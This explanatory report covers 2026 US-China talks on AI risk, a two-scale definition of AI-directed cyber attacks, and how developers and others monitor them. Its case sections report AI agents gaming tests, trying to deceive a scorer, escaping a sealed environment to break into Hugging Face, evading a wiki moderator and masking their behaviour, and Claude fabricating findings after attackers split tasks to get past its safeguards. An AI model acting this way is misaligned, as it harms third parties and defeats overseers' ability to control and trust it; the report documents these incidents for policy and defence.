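# Government talks on AI-directed cyber attacks and the sharing of threat intelligence by AI developers

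## The 2026 talks between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China opened official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the first devoted to the subject since Donald Trump began his second term as president in January 2025. The talks developed around three meetings between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By the end of November the two governments had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue and to set up an alert channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to US officials, they also had a spoken understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions. The United States had hoped to go further. It wanted to discuss cooperation in monitoring AI-directed cyber attacks, in which an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps of an intrusion, and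 it suggested that AI companies in both countries share information to prevent them.

In this section, a developer is a company that trains and offers advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or Moonshot AI in China. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools such as a browser or a terminal. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. Export controls are rules that ban sales of goods or technology abroad or require a license for them. Here they mainly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

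### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Xi and the previous US president, Joe Biden, launched an AI dialogue in 2023. It led to a round of talks in Geneva in 2024, and both governments later declared that humans, not AI, would keep authority over the launch of nuclear weapons. Shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the dialogue had achieved little else and that the two governments were considering a new channel. The new channel might cover unexpected behaviour by models, autonomous military systems, and the misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state groups. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was leading the American side. Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name his counterpart, although a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min,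 had joined the preparations.

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue about it, as the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported. Washington issued no matching statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, had a title about historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and concluded that they meant different things by the stability they both claimed. The White House advertised practical wins, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. A dialogue that involved no purchases fitted the Chinese account better, which may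 be why only Beijing announced it.

Reuters reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration was interested in talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month.

A Reuters report from early September, published in The Korea Times as *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, gives the fullest account of what each side wanted. An anonymous source familiar with the planning described the US agenda. Besides cyber attacks and the proposal to developers, US officials wanted to raise distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which they accuse Chinese companies of doing with American models. They were also worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking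 ability of Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic. Chinese officials saw the dialogue as a major result for the leaders' summit in Washington. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told Reuters that the Chinese side doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. This account calls for some caution because the agenda was still changing, a Treasury spokesperson denied any plan for a meeting, and the cyber items rest on one person's description of what the US wanted to discuss.

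People who hold no government office did part of the preparation. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue on AI, the diplomats' term for talks between private citizens. His Chinese counterparts come from Tsinghua University and large AI companies, and participants told the Wall Street Journal that they had discussed the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability. By September, according to Reuters, Mundie was also sounding out Chinese contacts on the US proposals for the official dialogue. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, took part in a "Track 1.5" meeting in Beijing, where officials join private experts informally, and wrote that the two sides had discussed AI guardrails there too. Such meetings let a government try out an idea without committing to it, but outsiders learn very little about them because nobody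 has to publish a result.

Reuters' sources had expected official talks in mid-September. Both sides acknowledged a meeting in New York on Sunday 20 September between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, which the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it as a round of economic and trade consultations and mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused that weekend on creating the alert channel.

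Bessent and He are their governments' chief economic negotiators, and the two countries have discussed AI alongside trade ever since. Reuters' sources had mentioned Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Communist Party's top committee and coordinates Chinese technology policy, as an alternative to He. They thought that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, might also attend. An advantage of using the trade talks was that the lead negotiators already met often. It is not known whether cyber security specialists also took part.

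### What the two governments wrote in September

Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September, with the leaders' main talks in Washington on the last two days. Trump wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks.

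Each government then published a list of results, and the evidence for these is much firmer than for anything in the preceding months. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and includes an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same commitments as its seventh item, under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The wording is so similar that the negotiators presumably agreed on it together.

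The Chinese list differs slightly from the American passage, placing the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the New York meeting as the first, although Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural. The Chinese item does not name a head of delegation or an agency to answer the line, and it does not define an incident. Neither it nor the quoted American passage mentions cyber attacks or the sharing of information between developers. A separate sentence in the Chinese document commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so the AI channel and the military channel are separate projects.

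The name of the technology became a minor point of diplomacy. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he argues makes intelligence sound "fake". According to the White House, he and Xi agreed at the summit to use "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Asked about the discrepancy, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that this reply neither confirms nor denies Trump's version. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that day announced as the start of an era. In American documents since then, "SI" means AI. Specialists use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, so a reader who takes the US texts in that sense will misread them.

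The two governments differ more over the purpose of the dialogue. Guo, the Chinese spokesman, called it an "intergovernmental dialogue" on 28 September and presented it as a path towards global governance of AI with the United Nations at the centre. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent wanted protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

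### November

Bessent set out the American aims at greater length on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private body that promotes contact between the two countries. The Treasury released the prepared text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised it. Bessent presented the AI dialogue, along with two new boards for trade and investment, as one of the institutions of a calmer relationship. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and he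 confirmed the agreement on a direct line for serious incidents. The Reuters report does not mention the proposal to developers either. Shi and Liu (2026), writing for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported that Bessent, who leads the dialogue on the American side, said the countries were still "currently establishing" it, six weeks after the summit.

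Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the annual summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reported that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, joined them for a three-way meeting the same day, and that the three leaders issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The understanding on AI became public on 20 November, when Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, none of the written statements issued after the talks included it.

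Much therefore depends on Bessent's wording, which varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, he first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of barring it from acting autonomously in "major military actions", and finally of "no major military operation" starting without a person. The first version would cover a minor intrusion into an enemy's network, but the other two probably would not, unless somebody counted it as major. The earlier statement on nuclear weapons was far narrower, but both governments endorsed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the need for clear limits, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also pointed out that nobody has yet worked out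 concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war.

Trump supported Bessent's account in general terms. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times), and he told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulation for safety. At the APEC summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the role Beijing wants for the United Nations.

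Bessent said on CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The Commerce Department had tightened export controls on AI chips three days before the leaders met. In the same interview, Bessent blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack. That claim is too broad. Reuters had reported in September that agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July.

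The exchange promised for November probably took place only as part of the leaders' own meeting. The Korea Times had interpreted the September wording that way from the start, and Bessent announced in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Afterwards he mentioned a "robust discussion" of trade and AI among the leaders. Neither the Reuters report nor Bloomberg's, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, describes a separate session of officials; Bloomberg's refers only to earlier meetings between Bessent and He. Officials may have held a quiet working-level meeting, but there is no public sign that the dialogue has yet met as a separate body, with an agenda and a delegation on each side.

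The two governments could next discuss AI at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, which the United States hosts in Miami in December. Reuters expects Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. Published accounts mention no AI session in Miami, and trade may take up the time instead, since the two governments extended their tariff truce by only two months, from 10 November to early January, and have until then to replace it.

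The agreements so far leave most practical matters open. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. It is unclear how either government would know that an AI system, rather than a person, had directed an attack. Private developers hold most of the traces, and it is uncertain what an American company could share with a Chinese one, or with the Chinese state, without also helping a competitor or a spy. It is also unsettled who must report damage caused by a developer's own agents, and to whom. A warning is of little use if the government that receives it suspects a trick, and a promise of restraint is hard to check when it covers operations that both states conduct in secret. More fundamentally, it is doubtful whether two countries that compete over AI chips can cooperate on any of these matters.

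## What makes a cyber attack AI-directed

The US government wanted to talk to China about AI-directed cyber attacks, but neither government has published a definition of them. A loose definition would cover most modern hacking, while a strict one might exclude the cases that worry both governments. A workable test is whether the AI system chose and carried out most of the steps in an intrusion, regardless of whether a human ordered it. An intrusion means entering or altering a computer system without its owner's permission. Choosing a step means deciding what to do next based on what the last step found, for example abandoning a server that holds nothing useful and trying another. Carrying it out means running the commands rather than telling a person which ones to run.

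AI often plays a smaller part than this. A criminal may ask a chatbot for an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password, or for help with code that won't run. The criminal still decides what to do with the answer, so the attack is only AI-assisted. Ordinary malware can also run without human direction or AI. The WannaCry worm spread around the world in 2017 by following rules its programmers had fixed beforehand, whereas in an AI-directed attack nobody has written out the sequence of steps in advance.

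Real cases can be placed on two scales, the share of steps that the AI chooses and how far any human wanted the attack. On the first scale, "most" sets the threshold at half, although nobody can count steps exactly, and a single decision to break in may matter more than a thousand routine scans. At one extreme of the second scale, somebody picked the victim and ordered the attack. At the other, the agents were supposed to be doing something else, and their operator would have stopped them had it known. People who set an agent to work without caring how it gets results fall in between. An attack can be high on one scale and low on the other, as the two best-documented cases show.

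### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Over the next ten days the company investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

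The operators began by entering a target. Their software divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it obtained by intelligence value. It kept detailed notes, so the operators could resume after a break or hand their access to another team. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers commonly use.

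Human operators still approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further, and decided which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, to extract a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

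Anthropic puts the model's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent. Measured by time, its share in those two examples would be higher, at around 95 per cent if the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs. But humans made most of the decisions to break in, to use a stolen password on a sensitive system or to remove data. The campaign therefore qualifies as AI-directed by any count of labour, although the people in charge kept considerable control over where it went. Its place on the second scale is clear, because they wanted the attack and chose the victims.

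Anthropic derived its percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't publish the calculation. The peak rate of several operations per second does support the claim that nobody was typing each command. The attribution to China is harder to assess, because the report doesn't give reasons for it. It also doesn't name the victims or include indicators, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic could only see what happened on Claude, and it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders need such models too. But the report also disclosed a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards, which companies don't usually do without cause. The account is probably right in outline, but a Chinese diplomat could fairly object that nobody can check the accusation from the published text.

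According to the report, Claude also frequently overstated its findings during the attack and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to verify its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data, without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the intrusion. Three outside investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's premises, wrote another detailed account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

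OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent must break into a practice target through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents ran in an environment that was meant to be sealed from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards disabled so that the results would show their full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company offers to customers.

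According to METR, the experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and they turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. That would have been enough to pass, but they assumed that the scoring system would also read the record of their work to see how they had got the answers. They spent days trying to deceive such a check, although OpenAI had not set one up, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

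On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 took part in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. They went from running code on one unit to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the test runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

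The agents organised all this among themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods, and agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it, although METR found agents acknowledging in their written reasoning that it lay outside their task. No human chose the victim or approved a step, so the case is at the top of the first scale. It is close to, but not at, the "unwanted" end of the second, because OpenAI wanted its models to hack something, but not to carry out this attack.

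OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. OpenAI set the dates of METR's inquiry and could remove confidential material. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and they had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of some 1,300 long transcripts. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

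Even so, the evidence is stronger than for the espionage campaign, because the victim kept records too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company spotted the intrusion with its own AI-assisted detection and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own systems on 20 July, after an alert about activity there, and announced this publicly the next day.

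### The German website

A separate group of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit, that spring. The researchers who uncovered the episode, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), think the agents were doing a web-lookup task in which they were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway and used the site to pool answers.

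According to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator cleared up what looked like spam on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, they made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of activity in early July. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) gives a total of more than 15,000 edits and adds that the agents shared ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions and mask their behaviour. Fortune (2026) later reported that agents had reached 12 more websites.

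OpenAI accepted that its agents had written to several sites. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company called the episode misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called it a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputed this.

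Both scales put the website incident next to the Hugging Face one, since the agents chose the steps and nobody wanted the result. It is less certain that the website incident was an intrusion, because the site invited the public to edit it and the main barrier the agents got round belonged to OpenAI. One could argue that the moderator withdrew the invitation by deleting the pages, which would make the late June edits closer to trespass than those of May. But a definition that covers every abuse of an open website would also cover ordinary spam, so it seems better to treat this as an accident that fell short of an attack. Governments may still want to hear about such accidents, and there are many of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 cases of agents built by large developers doing things their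 users didn't want, such as escaping from tests or fabricating results.

### Criminal use

Less has been published about criminals' use of AI. The clearest case dates from the summer of 2025, when a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the model made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. That sounds more autonomous than the Chinese campaign, in which people chose the data. Yet Anthropic wrote in November that humans had been "very much still in the loop" and had directed the operations. Both descriptions may be accurate if the criminal steered the break-ins and left the business decisions to the model. In that case the attack falls near the middle of the first scale, though a single percentage may not show which decisions the AI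 made.

The same Anthropic report described a criminal with little technical skill who used Claude to build ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, and sold it as a service. Any attacks using it were not AI-directed, because the finished program ran like any other malware.

Reports from 2026 are more alarming but less detailed. In early December, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after what Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* called an AI-powered hack. The article doesn't identify a culprit or explain what the AI did, and the attack may not have been for profit. "AI-powered" could mean anything from AI help with writing an email to a fully autonomous intrusion, so the incident can't yet be placed on either scale.

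### What current models can do alone

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give a better idea of what an attacker could now delegate to AI. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for the attacker.

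*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and is given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research section. The table combines Help Net Security's figures with the counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

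| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. In the spring, AISI had tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two easier ranges. The model solved "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to solve "The Last Ones".

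The results have several limitations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network while the agents worked. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into, so the test mostly measured what they could do once inside. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

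On the first scale, the human contribution shrank to a single instruction. The spies of 2025 had to keep checking Claude's work because its reports were unreliable. An attacker has less reason to check the work of a model that succeeds in every completed run, at least against a network that nobody is monitoring. A model that fails a test can still take part in an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but agents built on it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, where they could draw on the discoveries of a more persistent model.

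### Hard cases

Suppose a company hires a security firm to test its network, and the firm's agent follows a connection into the network of a supplier who never agreed to the test. Humans wanted a lawful intrusion into the company's network, but nobody wanted the one into the supplier's. It therefore makes sense to judge the second scale separately for each victim. The work on the company's network is then not an attack, because the company gave permission, but the entry into the supplier's network is an AI-directed attack that nobody ordered. Hugging Face was a large case of this kind.

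An attack can be preventable even if nobody wanted it. On 27 June, eleven days before the events that led to Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Governments also test these models, so they can end up in the same position. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in an exercise covering seven models and 122 runs. If such an agent reached a foreign network, the government that ran the test would have to explain an intrusion it had not ordered.

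A second difficulty is the state operator who approves every step without reading it. Such an attack is AI-directed even though a human formally made every decision, because a person who would have approved anything has left the choice between alternatives to the AI. The spies in Anthropic's account came fairly close to this, with a few minutes to review hours of work, mostly through summaries that Claude had written. It would be hard to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one without records of how long each review lasted and how often the reviewer refused. The state is responsible either way, because its employee started the operation and wanted it to succeed. But a promise of human involvement may mean little, since an officer who approves unread summaries would arguably satisfy the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

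A criminal who uses an agent is an easier case when he names the victim. He wanted the attack as much as if he had paid a human hacker, and not knowing the method doesn't excuse him. The case is harder if he only tells the agent to make money and it breaks into a hospital, because he didn't choose the hospital, or even hacking. But he left the means open and meant to keep the proceeds, so his case is much closer to that of the spies than to OpenAI's. Police would want to treat him as a criminal, and a definition that let him claim the attack was an accident would be of little use to them.

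### Why the distinction matters to diplomats

States have different interests in different kinds of AI-directed attack. An intrusion that nobody ordered helps no government, and either the United States or China could be the next victim. Crime is also mostly a shared problem, although a government may be slow to act against gangs that only rob foreigners. But governments spy on each other in peacetime, no general treaty forbids it, and neither the United States nor China is likely to stop just because an AI system now carries out most of the operation.

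An agreement to monitor all AI-directed attacks would therefore require each side to help expose its own spies. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the 2025 campaign would have been among the first cases that China had to help investigate. The second scale offers a better boundary for talks, which could begin with attacks that no state ordered. The concerns Bessent stated in September, about agents that nobody can control and non-state groups with dangerous capabilities, are already mostly about such attacks.

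This boundary depends on intent, which the victim can't see. For four days after Hugging Face announced its breach, even OpenAI had not established that its own agents were responsible. Had the victim been a Chinese company with government clients, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected American intelligence in that time, and a later explanation that a test had gone wrong would have sounded like an excuse. A government whose spies are caught could also falsely blame a runaway agent. Telling an accident from a cover story would require seeing the instructions that the agents received, and the developer or whoever ran the model usually holds those records.

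## Monitoring: who can see an AI-directed operation

The developer of an AI agent usually holds the agent's instructions but often doesn't know what happened to the victim. The victim can see the damage but usually can't tell whether a person or an AI system caused it. Cloud companies, security firms and intelligence agencies hold other parts of the evidence. "Monitoring AI-directed cyber attacks" could mean collecting evidence from any of these five sources, and US officials have not said publicly which they want. Asianet Newsable, summarising the Reuters report on the planned talks, wrote that Washington would ask developers to "police themselves", which suggests that US officials were thinking mainly of monitoring by developers.

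### What a developer can see

When people use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can record their prompts and account details, including payment details and network addresses. If the model works as an agent, the developer can also record its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. Tool calls are the best evidence of an AI-directed attack because they show each scan, login and copied file in order, with the instruction that led to it.

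The developer has this evidence immediately. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that block some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or bulk data theft. Attackers and defenders make many of the same requests, so the company also runs a programme that lets verified security professionals continue riskier work. Blocking helps the victim only if it is quick. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

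The account used in an attack may not identify the attacker. Software connects to a model with an API key, a kind of password that also determines which account is billed. Criminals steal and resell these keys. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Other attackers use relay services that pool many accounts at several developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recommends that developers look for the network traces of these services.

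A developer also cannot follow an attack once it moves outside the model. Guru and her colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 per cent to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Anthropic therefore saw most of these people preparing, but if they ran the malware elsewhere, it had no record of whom they hit. The sample leaves out accounts with too little detail to classify. Use during live break-ins also grew over the year, so these proportions may be changing.

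### Why most flags are false

When a chatbot has many users and few are attackers, automated detection can flag far more innocent users than attackers. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and, to use three invented rates, one in a million is an attacker, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The detector would catch 1,188 attackers and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other users.

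There are then 1,200 attackers, and the detector catches 1,188 of them. It also flags about 1.2 million innocent people. The share of flags that are real is

1,188 ÷ (1,188 + 1,199,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If staff spent five minutes on each flag, they would need 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time employees.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching every attacker, which would add only 12 real cases. If the developer ran a second check on the flagged accounts, with the same error rates and with mistakes independent of the first, 1,176 attackers and about 1,200 innocent people would remain. About half the flags would then be real. In practice the second check would do worse, because both checks are likely to flag the same innocent people, such as a student practising on a test server.

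### From a flag to a named campaign

Investigators therefore need evidence that a single conversation can't provide. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that gets its leads from detection software, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners and public sources. The team reviews the activity, tries to identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. It may then share what it has learned.

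Investigators look for features that separate accounts share, such as instructions, tools, servers or targets, and for personal details that the operators accidentally reveal. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking users who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. In another case, the operator's language, methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage, and public reports already connected the activity with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The second attribution is firmer because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's records alone.

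OpenAI's reports, which mostly concern propaganda and fraud, show how revealing prompts can be. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user kept returning to have status reports on the same campaign polished. In October, OpenAI exposed a fake Russian think tank partly through internal reports that its operators had written with ChatGPT. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* adds that the operators had asked for help finding events they could falsely take credit for. A developer's logs reliably record what users typed, but the reports in them may include lies meant for the users' employers.

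Google and Microsoft have an advantage here because they also run clouds and sell security services. Google combines records from its Gemini models with those of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers who use AI throughout an operation. They use features that work as intended and also trick models into ignoring their safeguards. In July, Microsoft published an analysis of how hackers were stealing data and delivering malware through hotel wifi. Anthropic later recognised the method as that of the Russian spies whose use of Claude it could see, so the two companies had described different parts of the same operation.

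These investigations mainly help future victims. Anthropic's September report covers accounts the company shut down as early as December 2025, though Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

### Cloud companies and victims

A cloud company, which rents out computers and storage, knows who pays, how much computing power each customer uses and where the traffic goes, but it doesn't normally look at what customers run. It could notice a sudden demand for AI chips within hours. But universities and medical research centres already use so much computing power that they can easily overlook an intruder's AI system, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*.

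Attackers also work from inside other people's cloud accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated a criminal who had broken into one organisation's cloud and set up a team of AI agents there. The agents stole thousands of passwords and keys from other organisations in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses. To the cloud company, it would have looked like the customer's own activity.

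The victim's security staff can see logins, commands and files leaving the network. They have the best evidence of harm, but they rarely know who sent the commands, and an intruder with a valid password looks like an employee. Detection times vary widely. Hugging Face's staff discovered OpenAI's agents within days, while some North American research organisations did not notice a suspected Chinese group, UNC6508, for more than a year. Very fast activity may suggest that software is making the decisions, though ordinary scanning programs are also fast.

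### Security firms and intelligence agencies

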